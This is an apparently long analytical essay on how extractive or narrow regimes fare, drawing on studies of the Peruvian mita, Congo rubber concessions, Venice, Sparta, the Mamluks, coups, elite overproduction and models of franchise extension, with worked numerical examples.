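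Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) examines a system of forced labour that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The paper compares districts on either side of the boundary of the area that supplied these men. Modern household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

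Extraction also took place outside the boundary, where large landowners settled and employed indigenous workers on harsh terms. The Spanish authorities had kept such estates out of the mita area so that they would not compete with the mines for labour. Dell argues that the landowners' secure property and political connections, which the mita districts lacked, later brought roads to the districts outside. So she found only that one form of extraction did more lasting harm than another.

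Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero studied a more violent case in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021). King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, gave private companies the right to collect rubber across large areas. Their agents took hostages and beat or killed villagers who did not deliver enough. People inside the old boundaries of these concessions now have less schooling, less wealth and worse health than those just outside. Their village chiefs provide fewer public goods and are more likely to have inherited the post. Yet Lowes and Montero also found that people inside the concessions trust one another more and are more willing to share income.

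Forced labour in Java had a different legacy. From the 1830s the Dutch made peasants grow sugar cane and other export crops, and had nearly a hundred sugar factories built to process the cane. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020), Dell and Benjamin Olken compared places near these factories with nearby places that would have suited a factory equally well. The areas near the factories are now richer, more industrial and better educated, with better roads and railways. Villages that had to grow cane for the factories also have more schools. Sugar cane spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to build processing plants and transport near the fields, and other industries could use them afterwards. Dell and Olken compared some parts of Java with others, so their results don't show whether the island as a whole gained or lost from Dutch rule.

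These studies provide strong evidence that extraction can impoverish people for a very long time. They provide much less evidence about whether it weakens the people who do the extracting. The mita supplied the Spanish crown with silver for more than two centuries, while the harm fell on villages that had no say in its government. Leopold lost the Congo in 1908 after an international campaign against the atrocities there forced the Belgian state to take it over. Poor schooling in the rubber districts a century later came too late to harm him.

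### Democracy and growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a 2019 paper by Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, gives the best-known estimate of what autocracy costs a modern economy. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that 25 years after a country became a democracy, its income per head was about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

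The main difficulty is that countries often become democracies after a slump. An economy that then recovers will appear to have gained from democracy even if it would have recovered anyway. Acemoglu and his co-authors controlled for each country's income in previous years, but that works only if those figures capture everything about the slump that matters for later growth. Markus Eberhardt, who allowed the effect to differ between countries, estimated an average gain roughly half as large as theirs. Unreliable growth figures, on the other hand, may make the gain from democracy look too small. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third.

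Park (2025), in *Divergence of Modernization*, accepts that recent studies increasingly favour democracy but points out that many of the fastest-growing poor countries have been autocracies. This is partly because most poor countries are autocracies and poor democracies often revert to autocracy, so many of the fastest growers would be autocracies even if regime type made no difference. But these cases show that autocracy is compatible with decades of rapid growth, and an average loss of 0.7 points of growth a year is small compared with the differences among autocracies.

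### Venice after 1297

Medieval Venice is one of the clearest examples of a ruling group that closed both politics and trade to outsiders. Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler traced its history in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014). Much of the city's early trade relied on a contract called the colleganza. An investor who stayed at home supplied most or all of the capital, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad and kept part of the profit. This meant a man with little money could join a voyage and, with luck, return rich enough to invest in the next one.

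Merchants who had grown rich this way wanted a share of power. In 1032 Venetians stopped the doge, their head of state, from treating the office as a family possession, and after 1172 a Great Council increasingly limited the doge's power. For more than a century, wider access to trade and wider access to politics supported each other.

The older families then began to protect themselves from further newcomers. A reform in 1297 made it easy for recent members of the Great Council and their relatives to return to it, and much harder for anyone else to join. The council at first grew to more than a thousand men, because the reform brought in most families that already had a strong claim, but over the next quarter-century membership became hereditary in practice. The same families also restricted trade. The state took control of the galleys on the most profitable routes and allowed only nobles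 to bid at auction for the right to operate them. Commoners gradually disappeared from long-distance trade, and the colleganza fell out of use.

The republic nevertheless lasted until May 1797, when the Great Council voted to dissolve itself as Napoleon Bonaparte's army approached. The republic had survived a conspiracy by discontented nobles in 1310, several plagues, and repeated wars with Genoa and the Ottoman Empire. Its rulers occasionally reopened the nobility when they needed help. In 1381 they admitted thirty families that had given money and men for a war against Genoa, and in the seventeenth century they sold noble status to pay for the defence of Crete.

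Closure may well have cost Venice a good deal of wealth, but the amount is hard to establish. The city remained among the richest in Europe for at least two centuries after 1297, and its later decline coincided with the rise of Atlantic trade and Dutch and English competition, which would have hurt an open Venice too. No one can know whether a broader republic would have lasted longer. Venice's rival Genoa had a much more turbulent political history and fell under French control in 1797, the same year Venice fell. Venice was exceptionally durable, so its history doesn't show how long a typical closed elite survives, but it does disprove the claim that a group which shuts others out of trade and politics must destroy its own regime within a few generations.

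### How much slow growth raises the risk of breakdown

Economic failure makes regimes more likely to fall, according to the estimates by Djuve and colleagues introduced earlier. For 1789 to 2014, each additional percentage point of growth in income per head lowers the odds of breakdown in the following year by about 1.5% (a log-odds coefficient of −0.015). For 1946 to 2013, using the regimes identified by Geddes and colleagues, it lowers the odds by about 4.5% (−0.046). The size of the standard errors indicates that they measured growth in percentage points.

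If growth is three points lower, the odds of breakdown are higher by a factor of

e^(3 × 0.015) ≈ 1.05

on the long-run estimate, and

e^(3 × 0.046) ≈ 1.15

on the post-war one. The average autocracy after 1946 had a yearly hazard of 4.9 per cent. Multiplying its odds by 1.15 raises that hazard to about 5.6 per cent and cuts its expected lifetime from about 20 years to 18. Three points is a large slowdown, about the difference between a fast-growing economy and a sluggish one. The 0.7 points that Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute to democracy would change the odds by only about 3 per cent, even on the larger estimate.

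Extraction might weaken a regime more by keeping the country poor than by slowing its growth. A country with half the income per head of another has odds of regime breakdown about 13 per cent higher in the data since 1789, and about 25 per cent higher in the post-war data. This comparison applies to the bandit who halves his country's output. But when Djuve and colleagues compare each country only with itself at other times, they cannot distinguish the effect of income from chance. Some of the apparent danger of poverty may therefore come from other lasting differences between rich and poor countries.

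Djuve and colleagues find that slow growth is followed by more coups and more successful uprisings, but not by more regime changes guided by the rulers themselves. The link is clearest between 1913 and 1995. There is no clear link before the First World War, and the estimate for the years after 1995 is too imprecise to show whether it has continued. Poverty predicts successful uprisings better than slow growth does, at least since the First World War, though between 1789 and 1848 uprisings brought down regimes more often in richer countries.

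Rulers in an economic crisis can also change their regime before others overthrow it. Knutsen and Djuve studied this in *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within*, using data on more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2018. Unlike the earlier study, theirs found that crises make changes from within more likely. But when they separated the kinds of change, crises systematically preceded only self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power, and other changes that did not liberalise the regime. So if an economic crisis leads a narrow regime to reorganise itself, there is little reason to expect a broader regime to result.

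Even a ruler who opens up the political system may later reverse the reforms. In 1991 Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire faced unrest and army mutinies and was running short of money for his supporters. Nygård and Knutsen (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, recount how he legalised other parties, promised free elections and joined a coalition government. He reversed course a couple of years later, after he had regained the army's support.

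Another weakness of the growth figures is that the prospect of a breakdown can itself slow the economy, because investors who expect a coup or revolution may move their money abroad. Measuring growth a year before the breakdown doesn't remove this problem, since people can often see trouble coming earlier than that. Slow growth also has many causes besides extraction, including droughts, wars and falls in export prices. Extraction must therefore cause a smaller share of breakdowns through slower growth than these estimates alone would imply.

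### Famine in North Korea and slowdown in the Soviet Union

North Korea's regime survived an economic disaster far worse than an ordinary recession. The country lost cheap Soviet fuel and other supplies around 1991, and floods in 1995 ruined harvests that were already too small. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's output fell every year from 1990 to 1998. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the population. The regime's founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994 as the famine was beginning, but his son took over without an open challenge, and his grandson followed in 2011.

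The regime's policies made the famine much worse. It had collectivised farming, made private trade a crime and ranked people by their supposed loyalty, and the capital and the security forces had better access to food than the industrial cities of the north-east. But these policies also protected the regime. Starving people had no independent organisations, and many spent their days looking for food. The people with weapons had the most to lose from a change. Foreign food aid also eased the pressure, as did illegal markets, which officials increasingly tolerated.

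Olson had given a general reason to expect this a few years earlier. Anyone who joins a revolt bears all the personal risk of doing so but receives only a tiny part of the benefit if it succeeds. Millions of people may therefore leave a ruler in place even though they would be better off without him. Olson thought that even rulers who inflict terrible suffering can survive if they are resolute, and that when they fall, it is usually for some other reason, such as a disputed succession.

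The Soviet Union fell after much milder economic trouble. Western estimates put its growth at nearly 6 per cent a year in the 1950s and about 2 per cent by the early 1980s. The state had already moved most of the available workers from farms into industry, and more investment in the same kinds of factory brought smaller returns. Managers had little reason to try new methods, because success usually brought them a higher production target. Even so, the economy was still growing when Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985. The same regime had survived the famine of 1932 and 1933, in which millions of people died.

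The outcomes differed in large part because the leaders responded differently. Stalin met the earlier famine with more repression and stopped peasants from leaving the worst-hit areas. Gorbachev came to believe that reviving the economy required less censorship, contested elections and weaker party control. These reforms let opponents organise, especially in the non-Russian republics, and disrupted central planning before markets could replace it. Output then fell sharply. By the time hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, much of the state no longer obeyed them.

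The slowdown was probably necessary for this sequence, since Gorbachev would have had much less reason to attempt such risky reforms in a booming economy. Extraction and rigid control can undermine a regime when its leaders try to repair the damage. North Korea's leaders saw what had happened in Moscow and avoided political reform.

### When development endangers the ruler

Economic success can threaten an autocrat as well. South Korea's military rulers built infrastructure and new industries after 1961, and their growing economy made education much more valuable. Park describes how parents who had lived through severe poverty put their money into their children's schooling. In 1987 students and urban professionals filled the streets and forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections. The generals in Seoul had delivered some of the fastest growth in the world and lost control of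 how leaders were chosen. The Kim family, meanwhile, kept power through a famine. (The generals' own candidate did win the 1987 election, after the opposition split its vote.)

Park models this danger. Education makes workers more productive, but it also makes some of them more willing to protest. A ruler can invest in courts, schools and administration, or keep the money. While the country is poor and few people have much education, investment brings him large gains at little risk. As the educated population grows, each further improvement makes a successful revolt more likely, and at some point he cuts investment. The country grows quickly and then gets stuck at a middling level of income. A ruler who can show that his country outperforms democracies may delay this point, though not indefinitely, because fewer people then want to replace him.

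To see whether real economies behave like this, Park compared autocracies that later became democracies with those that did not. In those that democratized, the expansion of secondary schooling was associated with significantly slower growth, as one would expect if worried rulers were holding the economy back. But Park grouped the countries by what eventually happened to them and presents the pattern as descriptive. The slow growth might instead have come first and helped to bring down regimes whose citizens were already well educated.

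Economies often slow down in the years before an autocracy gives way to democracy. The usual explanation is that the slowdown weakens the regime, but in Park's model a ruler who already feels threatened slows the economy to stay in power longer. If Park is right, some of the link that Djuve and colleagues found between slow growth and breakdown could reflect rulers' attempts to save themselves.

But South Korea is not typical of rich or fast-growing autocracies. Djuve's *Regime Transitions Revisited* (2020) reviews the long debate over whether development brings democracy and calls the supporting evidence "not overwhelming". One study she cites, by Ryan Kennedy, found that development makes a change of regime less likely, but makes any change that does occur more likely to lead to democracy. If that is right, a ruler who keeps his country poor runs a somewhat greater risk of losing power,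 and its people have a smaller chance of getting a broader government if he does.

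## Whether narrow ruling groups break up from within

Economic failure threatens a ruler only if somebody acts on it, and the ruler's own allies are usually best placed to do so. Aristotle thought oligarchies were less safe than democracies because oligarchs can fall out with one another as well as with the people.

### Why allies turn on a ruler

Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or their country's own rules. Among the 303 cases where he could establish how the leader fell, members of the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Because the sample includes only leaders who lost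 power in these ways, it doesn't show how often autocrats fall.

Svolik's explanation is that a dictator cannot make a believable promise to share power. He needs generals, party leaders or rich families to help him govern, and they want a share of power in return. Courts or voters can stop a democratic president who exceeds his constitutional powers, but a dictator's allies can only threaten to overthrow him, and that threat does little to deter small power grabs. Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 to him and he would lose all of it in a failed coup. If the dictator takes a tenth of it, the ally still has 90, so he should join a coup only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of restoring what he lost. If the dictator tried to take half at once, a coup with a little over a 50 per cent chance would be worth the risk. A dictator can therefore gain a lot of power in small steps, each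 of which leaves his allies less able to stop the next.

Few dictators gain full control over their allies. Allies who see where the ruler's small steps lead may try to remove him early, and because so much happens in secret, they may also move against a ruler who was planning nothing. Dictators who do gain full control no longer have much to fear from their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Gaddafi. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers are most likely to purge elite rivals when the risk of a coup is low, for example just after taking power in a coup themselves.

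A ruling group can sometimes hold together without enforceable promises, because each member fears that one expulsion will lead to another. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, illustrate this with Stalin's last inner circle. They give Stalin 20 units of power, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria 10, Bulganin 5, Malenkov 4 and Khrushchev 3. Any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the others. After Stalin dies, the three weakest men hold 12 of the remaining 22 units, enough to eliminate Beria. They should then stop, because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two would have a majority on his own and could remove the other.

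The three did turn on Beria, who was dead by the end of 1953, and then on one another. Khrushchev had pushed out Malenkov and Bulganin by 1958, and his colleagues removed him in 1964. Under Stalin the losers had usually died. Egorov and Sonin count 40 men who joined the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, between 1919 and 1952, and the committee ordered the execution of 17 of them. Yet one-party rule lasted until 1991.

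Coups against dictators often leave the rest of the population no better off. Before 1990, about a third of successful coups only replaced the leader, and more than half set up a new dictatorship. Since 1990, about 40 per cent have led to democracy within two years, but half have produced another dictatorship. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) found that coups in countries that were already autocratic had uncertain and sometimes positive effects on growth. A new ruler may manage the economy better and still collect the same rents.

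China shows that a narrow regime can also change its leaders without a coup. After Deng Xiaoping's reforms in the 1980s, its leading committees met regularly and followed formal rules, and holders of the top government posts could serve at most two five-year terms. The regular meetings helped members see whether the leader was keeping to the bargain. Svolik thinks these rules worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because two evenly matched coalitions backed them, whereas Mao and Deng had been too powerful for any rule to restrain. Later events support his view, since China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi Jinping stayed on. The Communist Party has kept power both with the limit and without it.

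### Keeping a rival group out

A ruler who fears a coup can also keep likely plotters out of the government. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), the political scientist Philip Roessler used data on which ethnic groups held power in African governments after independence. When rulers excluded a rival group, its members became less likely to stage a coup, because they no longer had soldiers and offices in the capital. But they became more likely to start a civil war.

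Congo is a clear example of a ruling group breaking up from within. Laurent Kabila took power there in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi officers. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandans to leave because he feared they would overthrow him. Within days a rebellion backed by Rwanda began in the east, and the war that followed was one of the deadliest since 1945. One of Kabila's bodyguards shot and killed him in 2001, but his son succeeded him and governed until 2019.

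Exclusion did terrible damage to Congo, but a ruler might still choose it because a coup can be over in a night, while rebels have to fight their way to the capital and many never get there. Counting only coups would miss these rebellions and make exclusion look safer than it is.

Many African rulers have instead shared government posts among ethnic groups. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, whose work Egorov and Sonin cite, found that ruling coalitions in Africa are fairly large and that ethnic groups hold posts roughly in proportion to their size. These coalitions are broader than the usual picture of one tribe taking everything. But the ruler can take a cabinet post back, so holding one does not guarantee a group lasting inclusion.

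### Loyal officials and hidden opinions

Rulers depend on subordinates to warn them about plots, unrest and failed policies. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) presents a model in which a ruler may deliberately choose a subordinate who is bad at this. A capable subordinate is better at recognising a serious threat, but he can also tell when the ruler is likely to lose, which is when he gains most by changing sides.

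Suppose a capable minister detects 90 per cent of plots but joins the plotters in 40 per cent of the cases he detects. He then stops 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. A dull but loyal minister who detects only 60 per cent of plots and reports them all protects the ruler better. If the capable man would defect in only 20 per cent of cases, he would stop 72 per cent and the ruler should prefer him. A secure ruler can therefore afford talent that an insecure one cannot. (The problem would not arise with an official who could not change sides, which is one reason AI might matter to autocrats.)

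A ruler's choice between loyal and competent subordinates can also get worse over time. In Egorov and Sonin's later model, repression removes some threats, but a ruler who has killed his opponents can expect worse treatment if he falls. He then values loyalty even more, and nobody competent is left to stop a disastrous decision.

Evidence from China supports part of this. Egorov and Sonin cite a study by Bai and Zhou of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against much of his own party from 1966. It found that the campaign replaced the more competent members of the elite with mediocre people. Mattingly examined 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that the leadership favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when it worried more about threats at home than abroad.

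But the party has also found ways to promote capable people. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that after Mao the party avoided much of the trade-off by moving officials between posts and promoting from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu found that connections still mattered a great deal at the very top. China has also used village elections to learn about peasants' complaints, so an autocrat doesn't have to rely only on what officials choose to report.

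Poor advice endangers a regime when it leads to a war the regime loses. In 1982 Argentina's military junta seized the Falkland Islands, badly misjudging how Britain would respond. It lost the war and gave up power the following year. Mao, by contrast, stayed in power despite his disasters. His choice of weak, loyal colleagues probably made the disasters worse, but it also left fewer people able to remove him.

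Rulers face a similar difficulty with their armies. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that a competent army can endanger a ruler even if it has no wish to seize power. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have less reason to save the ruler from an uprising. They are more likely to fight for him against a radical movement that would destroy the whole elite.

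Ordinary people hide their views too, publicly supporting a government they privately dislike because it is dangerous to be honest when few others are. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. *Now Out of Never* (1991), his article on the revolutions of 1989, shows how it can make a regime look stable until shortly before it falls.

In Kuran's model each person will protest once enough others are doing so. Take ten people whose thresholds, as percentages of the group, are

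0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The first person protests whatever anybody else does. That makes 10 per cent, which isn't enough for the second, so the protest stops there. Now suppose a small grievance lowers the second person's threshold from 20 per cent to 10. She joins, which makes 20 per cent, so the third joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer who knew what everyone thought of the government but not their thresholds would have had no warning.

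The surprise of 1989 fits this account well. Kuran reports a survey in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. In Romania that December, Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn protests elsewhere, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. The army soon refused to keep shooting, and he was executed within days.

The same mechanism also explains why unpopular regimes last. If people keep hiding their views, the regime survives, and Kuran accepts that nobody can reliably predict when they will stop. Open discontent doesn't always bring a regime down either. Huge crowds filled central Beijing in the spring of 1989, but the army obeyed orders to clear them and the party stayed in power.

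### How Sparta ran out of Spartans

A ruling group can also become too small to defend what it holds. Sparta is the best ancient example. Its full citizens, the Spartiates, were a minority who trained for war while helots, an unfree population, farmed their land. Much of the best land was in Messenia, which Sparta had conquered. Herodotus, Xenophon, Aristotle and Plutarch give the following figures for the number of citizens.

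| Date | Spartan citizens | Ancient author |
|---|---|---|
| 480 BC | About 8,000 men | Herodotus |
| 479 BC | 5,000 at the battle of Plataea | Herodotus |
| 371 BC | 700 at the battle of Leuctra, of whom about 400 died | Xenophon |
| After Leuctra | Fewer than 1,000 | Aristotle |
| About 244 BC | No more than 700, perhaps 100 of them with enough land | Plutarch |

The numbers for the two battles cover only the citizens present, and historians think Sparta had perhaps 1,200 to 1,500 citizens in total just before Leuctra. Even so, a fall from 8,000 to about 1,000 in 109 years is a loss of roughly 1.9 per cent a year, or more than 40 per cent every thirty-year generation.

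War and a severe earthquake in the 460s BC killed many Spartan citizens, and a property rule kept their numbers falling. Every citizen had to contribute a fixed amount of food to a common mess each month, and a man who couldn't do so lost his citizenship. Sons divided their father's land, so if a man had just enough land to make his own contribution, two sons would each inherit only half of what they needed. Dowries and bequests also concentrated land in fewer hands. Aristotle says that women owned nearly two-fifths of the land, and that the territory could have supported 30,000 infantry.

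The men who dropped out and their descendants had little reason to support the system. Around 399 BC one of these lesser Spartans, Cinadon, planned a revolt. According to Xenophon, Cinadon took a possible recruit to the marketplace and had him count the Spartiates there. There were about forty, among more than 4,000 other people. An informer betrayed the plot before the revolt began.

Sparta sometimes freed helots to serve as soldiers but did not make them full citizens, so its losses became steadily harder to replace. The 400 citizens killed at Leuctra were about a third of the citizen body, whereas in 480 BC they would have been a twentieth. The Theban general Epaminondas then invaded and freed Messenia in the winter of 370 to 369 BC. This worsened the shortage of citizens, because those who lost estates there could no longer pay their mess dues.

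Sparta is strong evidence for the argument's first premise, since a rule that protected the elite's standards destroyed its manpower. But the decline was slow. More than a century passed between the peak in the ancient figures and the loss of Messenia, and it took a foreign army to free the Messenians. In Sparta itself, the old constitution survived until 227 BC, when King Cleomenes III overthrew it and enlarged the citizen body. A Macedonian army defeated him five years later.

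The Mamluks of Egypt kept up their numbers by recruiting outsiders rather than relying on their own children. Earlier rulers had bought them as boys, mostly from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them as soldiers and freed them. In 1250 the Mamluks seized power, and they went on buying boys in the same way, later mainly from the Caucasus. A Mamluk's son could be rich, but he seldom had the military career that led to the highest posts. The historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought ruling families usually lost their vigour within a few generations, admired this constant supply of newcomers. The same supply allowed the army to rebuild even after the Black Death.

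The Mamluks never learned to share power peacefully. More than forty sultans ruled in 267 years, an average of about six years each, and fellow officers deposed or killed many of them. For about a century most of the sultans came from a single family, but powerful officers often controlled them. Yet the regime lasted until 1517, when the Ottomans, who made better use of firearms, conquered Egypt. A ruling group that can recruit from elsewhere can therefore last for centuries while excluding the people it governs, even if its leaders are often overthrown.

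### Too many claimants for too few posts

Growth can also divide an elite. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory in 1991, and the scientist Peter Turchin later turned it into mathematical models. According to the theory, when the supply of workers grows, more of them compete for jobs or land, so wages fall and employers and landowners get richer. More people can then afford an elite education or way of life, but the number of powerful posts hardly rises. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the government and recruit followers among the poor.

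He combines the pressures in a single index:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) measures how ready ordinary people are to mobilise, based on wages, the size of the urban population and the share of young adults. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) measures competition within the elite, and state fiscal distress (SFD) measures the state's debts and loss of public trust. The theory multiplies these three measures, so it predicts that widespread poverty alone produces little danger while the elite is united and the treasury is full.

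Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, built the idea into a simulation of Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each state reserves for a class of warriors 5 per cent of what its land can support. The warrior class has room to grow while the state conquers new land, but the warriors keep multiplying after expansion stops. When they reach 85 per cent of the number a region can support, the state splits and its halves fight a civil war.

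Bennett's growth rate of 1.35 per cent a year gives a rough idea of the timing. If a warrior class starts at a third of its limit, and war and migration are left out, it reaches the threshold after

ln[(0.85/0.15) / (0.33/0.67)] / 0.0135 ≈ 180 years.

That is close to the two centuries over which Scheffer and his colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rises. The simulation also reproduces the number, size and duration of large states fairly well. But Bennett assumed that crowded elites cause civil wars, so a good fit shows only that the assumption is compatible with the record. Every state in the model has the same proportion of warriors, so the model cannot show whether narrower regimes split sooner. When a state splits, both halves have the same kind of elite as before.

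Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a difficult case for the theory. Samurai and their families made up about 6 per cent of the population, and after 1615 they had very little fighting to do. The regime gave them hereditary stipends and minor duties, tied them to their lords, and lasted from 1603 to 1868. Discontented lower-ranking samurai led its overthrow, but only after American warships had exposed its weakness in 1853. A surplus of elites may have contributed to the regime's fall, but the shoguns had contained that surplus for two and a half centuries.

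Turchin has at least made a prediction that could have failed. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe, with a peak around 2020. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev found that demonstrations and riots had increased in the United States and several European countries. The forecast deserves some credit, because many people in 2010 did not expect this. But it is only one forecast, and it was about unrest, which is much more common than the breakdown of a regime.

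### Diminishing returns on extraction

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives inequality a larger role. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), he describes settlements that start fairly equal, grow more unequal and often become unstable once inequality is high. He thinks people who seek status through domination tend to rise in such societies, and that wealth helps them gain political, military and ideological power.

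The book attributes the later decline to diminishing returns on extraction. Rulers begin with whatever is easiest to seize, such as stored grain. To get more, they need further conquests, more officials or heavier demands on people who have less to give, and each addition brings in less than the one before. Meanwhile, elites fight over the proceeds and corruption spreads. A drought or invasion that the society could once have survived may then destroy it.

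Some of Kemp's evidence concerns the same frustrated elites that interest Turchin. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, mentions his point that men who had failed the civil service examinations led several Chinese rebellions. Huang Chao, who captured the Tang capital in 880, and Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion in the nineteenth century, had both failed them. But the great majority of candidates failed, so an educated rebel leader was likely to be a failed candidate even if failure had nothing to do with his revolt.

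In Teotihuacan, a large ancient city in central Mexico, a narrow regime may have fallen from within and been followed by something broader. Kemp describes an autocratic early period with human sacrifice and then an apparent internal revolt, after which there are no clear signs of rulers and the houses are surprisingly equal in size. Kemp acknowledges that there are no written accounts of the revolt. The more equal city also declined after fire destroyed its centre in about the sixth century.

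One reviewer of Kemp's book, quoted on the review-collecting site Book Marks, says that Kemp admits to a good deal of educated guesswork about prehistory and that his thesis later "begins to fray badly". Ted Trainer, reviewing the book for Resilience, accepts the general diagnosis but calls Kemp's view of how states arose debatable and his remedies naive. According to the summary of G. John Ikenberry's review in Foreign Affairs, Kemp's causes of collapse include territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership, and it would be hard to find a fallen empire without at least one of these.

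The claim that every Goliath carries the seeds of its own demise can't be proven false, because it has no time limit. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of an event with Kemp, goes further and says that rising inequality lies behind every major collapse. Researchers could test that claim by using house sizes to compare inequality in societies that collapsed and societies that survived.

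Other parts of the theory are easier to test. Kirkus Reviews quotes Kemp as writing that states which subjugate women more strongly are more "prone to failure". Researchers could test this using a measure of women's legal position from long before any collapse. Kemp also argues that strong hierarchies arise where geography makes it hard to leave, because rulers have to bargain with people who can walk away. That claim would be wrong if equally harsh hierarchies were just as common in places that were easy to leave.

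## When needing people leads rulers to include them

Rulers have to bargain with people who can leave, and leaving is only one way of refusing to cooperate. People can also hide grain from the tax collector, desert from the army or stop work. Many explanations of how narrow regimes became broader start from this power to refuse. They share an argument with four steps:

1. Rulers need something that only the cooperation of many people can supply, such as labour, taxes, soldiers or information.
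2. Those people can withhold it together.
3. They don't believe in concessions that the ruler can withdraw once the danger has passed.
4. Rulers therefore grant lasting rights, such as the vote, to get the cooperation they need.

This dependence argument can fail at any step. A ruler who needs people's labour may be able to force them to work. A million scattered peasants may be indispensable but unable to act together. And people who trust a ruler's promises may settle for cheap bread and a pension. If the argument is right, though, rulers who stopped needing so many people would have less reason to grant or respect political rights.

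### Why an elite would give away the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why an elite may not be able to keep power by buying peace whenever trouble threatens. This would seem better for the elite than giving a poor majority the vote, after which it can expect to pay permanently higher taxes.

Suppose the poor receive 40 a year while the elite rules, and would receive 60 if the elite redistributed as much as it could. A revolt would give them 50 a year for ever, which is less than 60 because the fighting destroys part of the country's wealth. They can revolt only in some years, for instance when a slump or a lost war brings them together, and the chance of this in any given year is *q*. They value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so an income of 1 a year starting next year is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 9.

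A revolt is then worth 50 + 9 × 50 = 500 to the poor. If the elite instead redistributes only in threatening years, they get 60 now and an average of 40 + 20*q* in each later year, which is worth

60 + 9(40 + 20*q*) = 420 + 180*q*.

This is enough to prevent a revolt if *q* is above about 0.44. Below that, even the most generous temporary concessions are worth less to the poor than a revolt, because they know the payments will usually stop. The vote is worth 600 to them because it lets them set taxes every year. The elite would rather grant the vote than lose everything. In Acemoglu's terms, the vote turns the poor's momentary de facto power into de jure power.

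A larger reward for revolt makes temporary concessions less likely to work. If a revolt brought in 55 a year, such concessions would be enough only when *q* was above 0.72. If it brought in less than 40, the elite would not need to concede anything.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) correct the original result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, a note with the same main title as the original paper, and show that the boundary at 0.44 is less sharp than it looks. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the poor expect to get the vote the next time they threaten the elite. Full redistribution this year, followed by a wait for the vote, is worth about 549 to them, so they would accept this offer and the elite could delay the vote. But if the elite always delayed, the poor would have no reason to expect the vote. For values of *q* between about 0.07 and 0.44, the elite therefore does best to grant the vote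 in some threatening years and gamble on temporary concessions in others. Britain's history of defeated bills and long delays between reforms looks rather like this.

The more often the poor can threaten the elite, the less they need the vote. If *q* is 0.6, temporary concessions are worth 528, because both sides know that another threat will probably come soon. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance in the nineteenth century but kept real power from parliament. Britain and France had weaker workers' movements and extended the vote.

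In this model, the elite fears the poor more than it needs them, but the same reasoning applies if the threat is a general strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes. It suggests that people whom rulers steadily depend on may get decent wages and pensions without any political power. They have most reason to insist on rights when they expect their bargaining power to fade, as soldiers do when a war is about to end.

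### Fear of revolt in Europe

Researchers cannot directly observe how much a past government feared revolution, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use revolutions in other countries as a proxy. A revolution nearby can encourage a government's opponents and alarm the government, even if nothing at home has changed. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king watched revolution spread across central Europe and promised reforms, including wider voting rights, before it reached Copenhagen.

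Using data from 1820 to 1938, Aidt and Jensen found that one more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of men with the vote by about two percentage points and the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 per cent. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution. The result held when they controlled for income, schooling, city growth, war and the spread of liberal ideas. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain it away.

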